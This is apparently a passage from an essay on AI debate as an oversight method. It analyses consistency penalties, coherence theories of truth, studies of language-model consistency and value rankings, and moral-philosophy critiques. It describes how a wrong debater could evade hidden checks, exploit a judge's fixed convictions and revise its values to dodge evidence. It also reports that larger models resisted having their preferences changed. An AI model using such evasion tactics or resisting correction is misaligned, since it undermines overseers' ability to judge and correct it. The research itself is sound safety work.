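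Training for consistency is therefore most likely to help a model that is usually right already and whose mistakes have little in common. Moral mistakes often follow a pattern. A model that prefers inaction, or undervalues the interests of foreigners, will repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, and rewarding agreement among its answers will reinforce it. Moral questions also lack documents that could settle them. The trivia system earned its second reward for accuracy, whereas a debater earns it for persuading the judge. None of these experiments trained debaters, so the effect of adding a consistency penalty to debate is still unknown.

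### Making the penalty harder to evade

Developers could hide the checks or draw them at random to stop a debater preparing for particular questions, but this won't help much if the hidden questions follow familiar rules. Suppose a wrong debater has learned four kinds of check so well that each catches it only 3% of the time, while a fifth kind still catches it 20% of the time. Suppose also that every kind catches the honest debater 3% of the time. The wrong debater then wins 52% of debates with one question of each kind, but only 29% if all five questions are of the unfamiliar kind. Developers should therefore keep whole kinds of rule in reserve.

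Developers can't rely on hidden checks indefinitely. Once a hidden check affects the debater's reward, training will gradually teach the debater to pass it. If the check never affects the reward, it remains a useful test but doesn't discourage inconsistency. Developers could replace the checks regularly, but there may be few distinct rules that are acceptable under nearly every moral view. Hiding the rules also prevents the debaters from objecting to them in advance.

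Opponents can write new checks for every debate and aim them at the debater's weak points. This makes evasion harder, but a determined opponent will also find more contradictions in an honest debater. Suppose such opponents raise the chance of exposure per question from 0.20 to 0.50 for the wrong debater and from 0.03 to 0.20 for the honest one. If a single contradiction is enough to lose, the wrong debater's win rate rises from 29% to 45%, because both sides are now usually caught in one. If the debater with more contradictions loses, the wrong debater's win rate falls from 27% to 18%. Checks written by opponents therefore work better with a proportional penalty than with instant defeat. Penalizing opponents for false alarms would discourage them from presenting every apparent conflict.

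The judge could also penalize debaters for vagueness to discourage hedging. The commitment score is one way to detect a debater that refuses to affirm either side, but Mohammad and Hasan caution that rewarding commitment could make models overconfident. TinyLlama would rank first on commitment alone, even though it contradicted itself on every problem. Some reluctance is useful, since when Mohammad and Hasan raised the confidence a model called Phi-2 needed before its answer counted as taking a side, the share of problems on which it took a side fell from 58.3% to 13.7%, but its accuracy on those problems rose from 48.7% to 75.0%.

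An honest debater will often be unsure about moral questions, so a fixed penalty for uncertainty would push it to claim more than it believes. The judge could instead accept "it depends" only if the debater says what it depends on and gives a verdict for each possibility. For example, a debater might say that whether a newspaper should publish a politician's medical records depends on whether the illness would affect the politician's work. It should then say what the newspaper ought to do in either case, so that the opponent can test both answers. A debater that has no view could say so without a penalty, as long as its argument doesn't rely on the point. But if it tells the judge that the public interest clearly outweighs privacy in this case, it should have to say how strong the public interest must be to outweigh privacy in other cases.

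## Whether consistent answers are more often true

Penalizing contradictions helps a judge find the right answer only if right answers are more consistent than wrong ones. People assume something like this when they trust a story more because several witnesses tell it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the witnesses would make mistakes independently.

### When agreement is evidence

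Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and before hearing them we think "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). So when they agree, they are right about 84% of the time (0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)).

Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If the second person repeats the first person's answers, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time. Most pairs of sources are somewhere between copying and full independence. If the second person copies the first half the time and answers independently the other half, the answers they agree on are right about 75% of the time.

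Agreement can count against an answer. On a question with two possible answers, two independent people who are each right only 40% of the time are right 31% of the time when they agree. The number of possible answers also matters. If there are four, two independent people who are each right 70% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly will rarely make the same mistake, so they are right 94% of the time when they agree.

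Suppose a debater has to argue that employers may read their staff's private messages. It will answer every related question to fit this position, whether or not the position is right. Its tenth answer follows from the same plan as its first, so it gives the judge little more evidence than a person merely repeating a claim would.

Separate copies that can't see the transcript are somewhat more independent. If each copy has to work out its answer afresh, a slip by one probably won't recur in the next, so their agreement rules out some random mistakes. The judge can also question copies that have no side to defend, and approach the same issue from different directions. For example, the judge might ask one copy whether employers may read the messages, and ask another to draft a company's privacy policy. But all the copies had the same training, so they will still share any mistake they learned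 from it.

### Why coherence does not guarantee truth

Philosophers have studied the more general question of whether a more coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be true. Several results in probability theory show that it need not be. Coherentists think that beliefs support one another by fitting together, which might lead us to expect otherwise.

Klein and Warfield (1994), in *What Price Coherence?*, imagine a detective who suspects a man called Dunnit of murder. Dunnit had a motive and several witnesses say they saw him do it, but another credible witness says he was 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the other witness could have seen. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together much better. But the larger set contains one more claim that could be false, so the chance that everything in it is true can't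 be higher than before.

Merricks (1995) replied on behalf of coherentists that we should ask how likely each belief is to be true, not how likely they all are to be true together. Discovering the twin does make it more likely that Dunnit is guilty. Merricks's reply suits debate, where the judge mainly wants to know whether one claim is true. However, the detective had evidence of the twin, whereas a debater that invents a relevant difference to reconcile two verdicts makes its position more coherent without giving the judge any reason to believe it.

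Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, made the comparison between more and less coherent sets of claims fairer by considering sets with the same number of claims and the same initial chance of being entirely true. They also assumed that independent, equally reliable sources had reported the claims. They proved that even then, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is more likely to be true.

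To see why, let aᵢ be the initial probability that exactly i of the n claims are false. Let x be the chance that a source asserts a false claim, divided by the chance that it asserts a true one. A lower x means a more reliable source. Once the sources have asserted every claim, the probability that all of them are true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

The table applies this to two invented sets of three claims.

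| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | All true after the reports, x = 0.1 | All true after the reports, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% | 83% | 35% |
| Set B | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 92% | 31% |

Set B is more likely to be true if the sources are very reliable, and set A if they are less reliable. But how the claims fit together doesn't depend on how reliable the sources are. So whichever set we call more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability.

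In *Against Coherence*, Olsson (2005) proved a similar result for pairs of witnesses who are each either completely reliable or guessing. Olsson also stressed that agreement is no evidence of truth unless each witness has some credibility alone. For example, two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing separate coins are right half the time when they agree.

Coherentists can reply that coherence may still be a good sign of truth in most cases. Bovens and Hartmann themselves describe pairs of sets of claims in which the more coherent set is more likely to be true, no matter how reliable the sources are. Researchers can test whether this usually holds for AI systems' answers, at least on questions with known answers.

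### Consistent forecasters

Forecasts can help test whether consistent answers are more often true, because researchers can eventually check them against what happened. Paleka and colleagues measured how badly each forecaster broke a set of consistency rules and compared this with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, and left out forecasters that scored above 0.25.

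The table gives the correlation between rule violations and forecasting error for seven of the ten rules. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose exactly in step, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.

| Rule | Website questions | News questions | Does answering 50% to everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule extended to three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
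| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Every wording gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |

A forecaster who always answers 50% can't pass three of the ten rules. On the news questions, those three rules had the highest correlations. On the website questions, two of them had the highest correlations, but the third's was only 0.20. This suggests that consistency is better evidence of accuracy when a forecaster needs some knowledge to achieve it.

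Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules on two sets of questions with two scoring methods, and 0.92 is the highest of the 40 resulting correlations. They also had only a few forecasters, all built on models from 2024. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship but probably not all of it, because error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error. The ArbitrageForecaster experiment also showed that making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate.

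### Consistent answers that are wrong

These correlations compare whole forecasters, while a judge usually has to decide whether to believe a particular answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. They used four-option science questions and competition mathematics problems, and asked each one 50 times. The correlation between how often a model repeated its most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

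GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but not the most accurate ones. On the science questions, it gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with 28% of the answers it repeated that often being wrong.

Some of this agreement arose because the models tended to avoid option D, whichever answer was there. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the margins of error are wide.

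Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Despite the title, they tested models on answering finance questions, not judging debates. They took 800 questions from professional exams and financial reports, altered them in ten ways, such as rewording them or adding irrelevant text, and put them to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted a set of answers as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

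| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were much more likely to be wrong, but 60% of all errors were consistent. In more than three-quarters of those consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

These models were right more than 90% of the time, but when debaters defend opposing answers, at least one is wrong. If an answer had an even chance of being right before the check, and the same rates of consistency applied, a consistent answer would be right about 61% of the time and an inconsistent one about 16%. Inconsistency would then be fairly strong evidence of error, but consistency would be only weak evidence of truth.

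Questioning models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as would be expected if their mistakes were independent. In a smaller comparison, Ding found 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option. Some of the answer keys may be wrong, but the models had probably also learned the same misconceptions.

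Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four AI agents ten times each on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. The agents used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Answers were right 82% to 87% of the time when an agent followed at most two different sequences of steps across its ten runs on a question, and 41% to 65% of the time when it followed four or more.

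Consistent agents also did better on the 36 hardest questions, by 9 to 16 percentage points, when Mehta scored the answers more leniently. Under the original scoring, this relationship had seemed to reverse for three of the four agents because "Pasek and Paul" was counted as wrong when the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul".

Most of the consistent answers to hard questions were wrong. The original scoring marked 52 of 61 as wrong, and about 36 remain if we exclude those that differed only in form. This is partly because Mehta defined hard questions as those the agents usually got wrong. But a judge who doesn't know the answers can't tell which questions are hard in this sense, and a consistent answer to a hard question looks the same as a consistent answer to an easy one.

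Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points, because the runs tended to repeat the same mistakes. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the agents, but left about two-fifths of the questions unanswered.

### Training on errors that follow a rule

One possible reason models share mistakes is that they learn from texts that repeat the same error. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how this affects what a model learns by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For some models, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. For others, the errors consistently followed a false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b +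 c) = ab + c.

It is easy to overestimate how much a model prefers the truth. Suppose a model has learned only that half the solutions are correct and that the errors take ten equally common forms. It will give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution then beats any single error, although the model doesn't favor correct solutions over errors in general. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the possible errors and calculated

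share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …).

A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a share of 50%.

The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, learned to prefer correct solutions to random errors, but not to errors that followed a consistent false rule. Against random errors, it gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%. Comparing the correct solution with only the error that appeared in training would have given 77.6%, making the preference look about three times as strong. Against errors that followed a rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were the same length.

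Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims made in the first version of the study, including that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system is more complicated. In the experiment behind that claim, the correct solution won 47% of comparisons with a single error when there was one false rule and 79% when there were two. But its share of the total probability stayed at 48%. It won more comparisons only because the two false answers split the remaining probability.

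Models seemed to favor consistent errors over the truth only because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability.

The last claim was that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors. In the main experiment, only the largest did. The smallest gave correct solutions a share of 18.6%, partly because small models also give some probability to errors they have never seen. On a second set of problems, all but the smallest model preferred the truth.

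Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the errors were random, correct solutions had a share of 54–57%. When a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that the models could learn to predict it, the share fell to 43–45%. This drop may only mean that the models were less sure of the correct solution, not that they preferred the false answers. In one model, the correct solution was still almost twice as likely as the error that appeared in training.

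One false rule did score lower than the correct solution. It changed only the first multiplication in each problem and left the other steps correct. The correct solution's share against it was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so we don't know which consistent errors will score lower than the truth.

How often an error appears also matters. When 80% of the training solutions followed a false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

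If moral views behave like these false rules, learning to predict texts that consistently undervalue foreigners' interests won't remove that bias. This is only an analogy, since the experiments used small models and mostly mathematics problems, and none of the models had to persuade a judge.

### Choosing the answers that fit together best

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a more optimistic theory. They use "coherence" in a special sense, for how likely a whole set of answers is according to a model that has learned to predict text. For answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, it is

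log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone eats with burgers and fries. It gives mayonnaise a 30% chance with each food, mustard a 35% chance with burgers, and ketchup a 35% chance with fries. But people who put mayonnaise on one food always put it on the other, so mayonnaise with both has a probability of 30%, while mustard with burgers and ketchup with fries has a probability of only 17.5%. Choosing the most likely answer to each question therefore doesn't produce the most coherent pair of answers.

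One way to find coherent answers to many questions is to start with a rough answer to each, then repeatedly pick a question and have the model answer it again after seeing its current answers to the others. Qiu and colleagues tried a version of this with a small Llama model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, without any correct answers to learn from. Accuracy was often higher partway through than at the end, and they suspect that the model sometimes settled on answers that were coherent but poor.

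They also prove a guarantee for a version of the method that does use some correct answers. It looks for the set of answers that best combines coherence with accuracy on N questions whose answers we know. If the model needs b bits to encode the full set of correct answers, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy is at least

1 − √((4b + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N).

Suppose the correct answers take 100 bits and we know 10,000 of them. Then accuracy is at least 80%, with 95% confidence. If the model gives the correct answers lower probability, so that they take 400 bits, the guarantee falls to 60%. If they take 100 bits but we know only 1,000 of them, it falls to 36%. If we know none, there is no guarantee.

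Qiu and colleagues suggest that coherence alone can be enough to reach correct answers, because a pretrained model has learned many of them from its training data. They give a heuristic argument, not a proof. The result also depends on the data, since a consistent error that is common in the training texts will be easy for the model to predict and so will count as coherent.

They describe debate as an exact instance of their method, with two debaters taking turns to revise their arguments in light of each other's. But their version has no judge and no reward for winning. It shows that the debaters will tend toward arguments that are likely to appear together according to the model, but it doesn't show which side is right.

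One experiment by Qiu and colleagues bears on persuasive debaters. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to sets of about five related mathematics problems, and others meant to be wrong but convincing. A much weaker model found the deceptive solutions more plausible when it rated them separately, but the honest ones scored higher when it measured how much each solution helped predict the others. The researchers conclude that seeming plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. This goes too far, because a debater that applied a false rule everywhere could also give answers that predict one another.

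One objection is that their method might settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that false systems usually conflict with new observations, as they say the defense of slavery did with the idea of universal human rights. But that idea is a moral principle, not an observation, and a defender of slavery could avoid the conflict by rejecting it.

### How far moral questions meet these conditions

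Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a country should let people sell a kidney. Part of the dispute is factual, such as whether payment increases the number of donors and what happens to sellers' health. Consistency can be good evidence on these questions because hospital records and surveys provide separate information, and a debater that makes up one figure will have trouble matching it to all the others. The judge can also look up some of the answers to see how reliable the debater is.

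The debaters may also disagree about values, such as whether paying poor people for a kidney exploits them. Nobody can measure how often a model is right about such questions. If it is usually wrong, agreement between its copies makes their answer less likely to be right. The judge could test the model on cases that nearly everyone agrees about, such as selling a child's kidney. But a model that does well on those may still be consistently wrong about the disputed ones, as Mehta's agents were on the hard questions.

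Independent mistakes are also hard to find, because copies of a debater share their training and models from different companies learn from many of the same texts. Agreement between people from different moral traditions is probably better evidence, since a mistake in one tradition need not affect the others, although these people may still share the prejudices of their time.

Verdicts such as "permissible" and "wrong" leave few ways to disagree, so two mistaken answers will often match. Asking for details, such as how much sellers should receive, makes chance agreement less likely. However, a debater who applies a complete but mistaken theory will also give matching details.

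On questions of value, a judge can therefore treat a repeated contradiction as a reason to doubt a debater, but shouldn't trust a debater much more for avoiding one.

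## Value systems that are consistent and wrong

A debater could pass every consistency check and still have abhorrent values. One that thinks suffering is good can apply that principle to every case without contradicting itself, and more questions will only confirm that it is consistent.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. As Hopster (2017) explains in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, this Caligula must be perfectly coherent, imaginative and well informed. He knows that torture hurts, that other people will condemn and punish him, and that he could amuse himself in other ways. After considering all this, he still concludes that he should torture people.

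An opponent who described the victims' pain would tell him nothing new. If asked whether other people may torture him for fun, he could say yes and add that he would do his best to stop them.

The real Caligula was probably much less consistent. Nothing suggests he was especially reflective or well informed, and people with cruel views often get their facts wrong or make exceptions for themselves, which questioning can reveal. The philosopher Sharon Street, whom Hopster quotes, expects a perfectly coherent Caligula to seem "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being". Humans share most of their evolutionary history and many of their needs, so the values they would keep after full reflection probably overlap a lot.

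This is less reassuring about AI debaters. They learn from human writing, but they don't share our evolutionary history or needs. A penalty for contradictions would also train them to be more consistent than people are.

### What it means for a consistent debater to be wrong

Moral realists think moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. On their view, Caligula is mistaken, and his coherence is at best weak evidence for his views, since a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true.

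Realists then have to explain how we could find out which coherent value system is the true one. Street argues that evolution shaped our values, so if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, we have no guarantee that our judgments match them. Berker (2014) argues in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that even if evolution profoundly affected our moral judgments, we can infer little from this about what ultimately makes them true. If Berker is right, a judge still needs some way to recognize the truth.

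Street defends a different view, Humean constructivism, on which a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values together with the facts. In one of Hopster's examples, Laura thinks she has reason to order bluefin tuna. She opposes eating endangered species but doesn't know that bluefin tuna is one. Laura is mistaken by her own standards, and somebody else could point this out. Caligula has made no such mistake, so constructivists have to accept that he has reason to torture people. Everyone else still has good reason to stop him, because this follows from their values.

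Many people find this hard to accept. Hopster discusses a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old views and wants to say that he was wrong when he held them. A realist can simply agree, but a constructivist can agree only if something in the man's earlier values, combined with the facts, already counted against his racism. Hopster replies that if nothing did, it would be strange for the man to blame his earlier self for failing to see that racism was wrong.

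For a constructivist, a perfectly coherent debater can't be wrong about its own reasons, assuming it has values at all. But a judge usually wants to know what people should do, and that depends on those people's values. Caligula's advice is bad for nearly everyone else because it doesn't follow from anything they care about. The judge would therefore have to check whether a debater's answer fits the values of the people being advised, which would matter much more than whether it fits the debater's other answers.

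Judges may also disagree about whether a moral question has a single correct answer. In a study that Hopster cites, most participants classed the acceptability of early abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective only 15% of the time. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was 60% to 85%. A judge who thinks both sides of an abortion debate could be right may not know what choosing a winner means.

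### Reflective equilibrium and its critics

Irving and Askell's substitute for moral truth, reflective equilibrium, is also the most common method in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the version that John Rawls made famous. We start with our considered judgments, the ones we make when we are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose. We then look for principles that fit and explain them. For example, someone may believe that we should always do whatever produces the most happiness, and also that a sheriff must not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. If framing him would produce the most happiness, one of these beliefs has to change. We keep adjusting both principles and judgments until they agree. In the "wide" form of the method, we also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant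 theories from other fields.

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think the beliefs we feel sure of at the start are credible. If they are only prejudices, reflective equilibrium will produce prejudices that fit together. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgment is that we are morally required to kill people at random. This person could reach equilibrium by adjusting all their other beliefs to fit that one.

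Defenders reply that critics underestimate the process. Someone who has faced every serious objection to their views is usually more credible than someone with a few untested opinions. A person who keeps approving of random killing throughout the process is like a scientist who is committed to creationism whatever the evidence. Both may follow the right procedure and still reach an unreasonable result. T. M. Scanlon accepts this, and says we don't have to agree that someone is justified in believing the result, even if they searched conscientiously.

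Catherine Elgin thinks our starting judgments have some credibility of their own, so we shouldn't give them up without a reason. For Elgin, coherence supports a set of beliefs only if some of them were reasonable to begin with. Otherwise they may fit together only because we have ignored whatever conflicts with them.

A debater's statements during a debate are a poor source of starting judgments, because each answer can affect whether it wins. Answers from copies of the debater, questioned before anyone assigns them a side, are closer to what Rawls had in mind, but training may have given the copies judgments that few people would accept. Convictions that the judge writes down before the debate are the best candidates for a starting point, though they may include the judge's prejudices.

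### Do language models have coherent values?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences about the world. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent.

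Next, they looked for a set of scores that could explain each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average score μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

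Larger models were more coherent. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When these models could answer freely, such as when asked which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option they had scored highest more than 60% of the time.

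Some of the rankings were disturbing. In GPT-4o's rankings, one life in Japan was worth about as much as ten in the United States, and GPT-4o's own well-being ranked above that of a middle-class American. To compare lives across groups, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a ln N + b to the scores for saving N lives, with separate values of a and b for each group. If two groups have the same a, and b is higher for the first by 2.3a, one life in the first group is worth ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, though they were also less attracted to gaining power by force.

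These preferences are coherent only in the sense that they form a stable ranking. According to Mazeika and colleagues, a model with such a ranking may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. An opponent could expose this contradiction by asking one copy of the model for its general principle and asking other copies to choose between lives. But the debater can avoid a consistency penalty just as well by dropping the principle and openly defending the ranking as by starting to count lives equally.

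*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) replicated the rankings easily but found that they had little effect on how hard models worked. The scores correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices that seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, made on held-out pairs. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

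Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a favored outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better and the judges could tell, because when the researchers urged a model to do well, its entry won 76.8% of the time against one written without the encouragement. Entries written to benefit a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence that a model is motivated by it.

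This matters less for debate than for fears about AI systems pursuing their own goals, because a debater's verdicts can follow a biased ranking even if the debater doesn't want anything. Zhou and Ackerman also mention Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A verdict in a moral debate is more like advice than like performance on a task such as writing an essay.

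Using an AI judge might not help either. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings were more alike, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same data. If the judge undervalues the same people as the debater, it will not flag the debater's answers as wrong.

Developers could instead try to change the values directly. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members had profiles drawn from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside its training. But an assembly of Americans might undervalue foreigners, and the model would then learn to do so consistently.

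### Two debaters who pass every check

Suppose a rich country has a million doses of a vaccine, which would save 200 lives at home or 1,500 in a poorer country. One debater, the universalist, counts every life equally and says the country should send the doses abroad. The other, the nationalist, counts a foreigner's life as a tenth of a citizen's. By that measure, 1,500 foreign lives count as much as 150 at home, so the nationalist says the country should keep the doses. Each debater applies a precise formula correctly every time, so neither faces the pluralist's problem of weighing principles by judgment.

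Scanlon suggests comparing two equilibria by looking for the point where they diverged. The two people may have started with different judgments, revised them differently or considered different principles. At each point, we can ask who made the better choice. A judge could have the debaters trace their disagreement this way, as the debaters in the prime-number example narrow theirs to a single number. Here, the dispute narrows to whether a foreigner's life counts for less. The judge can't look up the answer, but can compare the two positions in other ways.

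### Convictions the judge will not give up

The judge can ask what else follows from each formula. If only the totals matter, the nationalist has to accept killing nine foreigners to save one citizen, because the nine together count as 0.9 of a citizen. The universalist has to accept killing one person to save two. Many judges would reject both conclusions but find the nationalist's worse.

Rawls treated some convictions, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, as "provisional fixed points" that a moral theory should respect. But a debater that knows a judge's fixed points can add exceptions to its value system to match them. The nationalist could add a rule against killing anyone and still discount foreigners' lives in decisions about medicine, trade and aid. The nationalist would then agree with the judge wherever the judge is certain, and any mistakes would be in cases where the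 judge has no firm view and most needs help.

The judge may also be certain of something false. A judge in a slave-owning society might have treated the right to own slaves as a fixed point, and a debater could have won by defending it.

Rawls also allowed us to set aside judgments that we make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with a person who has some far-right commitments but also feels a faint attraction to equality and liberty. If this person considers only their confident judgments, they lose the ones that might have corrected the rest. A persuasive debater could therefore give a prejudiced judge the sensible-sounding advice to rely only on what they are sure of.

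### What each side asks the judge to abandon

The judge could instead compare how many convictions they would have to give up to accept each answer, and how firmly they hold them. Suppose the universalist's answer conflicts with one conviction, that governments should put their own citizens first, and the judge is 90% sure of it. The nationalist's answer conflicts with three:

- Where a child is born should not decide whether it lives.
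- Scarce medicine should go where it saves the most lives.
- Rich countries owe help to poor ones.

The judge is 60% sure of each of the three convictions and 90% sure of the single one. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.4³, or about 6%. The chance that the single conviction is wrong is 10%, so the universalist asks for the smaller sacrifice, even though the judge holds the single conviction more firmly than any of the three. But if the three all rest on one assumption and are either all right or all wrong, the chance that they are all wrong is 40%, and the nationalist asks for less.

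A debater can exploit this by choosing how to count the convictions. The nationalist might describe all three as one sentimental attachment to equality. The universalist might divide one of them into separate convictions about children in Kenya, Peru and Laos. bhauth raises a similar question about when several inconsistencies count as one, but here the convictions belong to the judge.

The debaters can also disagree about whether general principles or judgments about particular cases deserve more weight. One may argue that we should trust principles because our reactions to particular cases are emotional, while the other may argue that we understand particular cases best. Reflective equilibrium doesn't settle this in advance, since it initially gives equal weight to judgments at every level of generality.

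The judge can limit these tactics by listing their convictions before the debate, noting roughly how sure they are of each and which depend on others. The list will be incomplete, and the debaters can still argue about cases the judge never considered.

### Facts that would change the verdict

Some disagreements about values disappear when the facts change. If the doses would save 2,500 lives abroad, the nationalist counts these as 250, which is more than the 200 at home, so both debaters recommend sending them. The judge can therefore ask each debater which facts would change its verdict, then check those facts first. The nationalist would change its verdict given evidence that the doses would save more than 2,000 lives abroad.

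A debater can change its values when the facts go against it. If hospital records support the figure of 2,500, the nationalist could say that a foreigner's life counts as only a twentieth of a citizen's. The 2,500 lives would then count as 125, and the doses would stay at home. To prevent this, the opponent can ask copies of the debater for the exact weight before anyone checks the records.

A more patient debater would get all its facts right. A judge who checks ten of its claims about vaccines and finds no errors may start to trust its claims about the value of foreigners' lives, although its accuracy about vaccines is no evidence that those claims are right.

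Debaters can also disguise a value judgment as a supporting theory. Suppose the nationalist argues that people have strong duties only to those who live under the same government. Asked why anyone should believe this, it replies that the theory explains why we may put our own citizens first. But that is the claim the theory was supposed to support. To prevent this circularity, the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that a background theory must have support that doesn't come from the judgments it is meant to justify. The judge can apply this rule by asking what reasons would remain for the theory if the disputed verdict were false, though a skilled debater will try to have such reasons ready.

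### Explaining a conviction away

A debater can also argue that a conviction is unreliable because of where it comes from. Peter Singer uses this argument against the common view that we may divert a train toward one person to save five, but may not push someone in front of it to save them. For millions of years, humans and their ancestors have been able to kill by pushing, but people have been able to divert trains only recently. According to Singer, we evolved a strong emotional reaction to the first kind of killing and none to the second, and this difference has no moral importance.

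The universalist could say the same about putting citizens first. Our ancestors lived in small groups that competed with strangers, so they evolved to favor their own. The nationalist could reply that universal concern appeals to safe and wealthy people because they have never had to depend on their neighbors. Both explanations might be accurate, but our concern for our own children also evolved, and few people would give it up for that reason.

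This kind of argument is easy to misuse because a persuasive debater can invent a plausible origin for any conviction that counts against its position. The opponent can test whether the debater applies it fairly. Before the nationalist's argument about wealth and safety comes up, the opponent could ask copies of the debater whether a view being held mostly by wealthy people is a reason to doubt it. If they say yes, the nationalist has to doubt any of its own views that are held mostly by wealthy people.

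Judges should give more weight to explanations they can test. An experiment can show that a conviction depends on the order in which people read two cases, and hardly anyone thinks the order is morally relevant. Nobody can run a similar experiment on our evolutionary history.

### Changing the judge one step at a time

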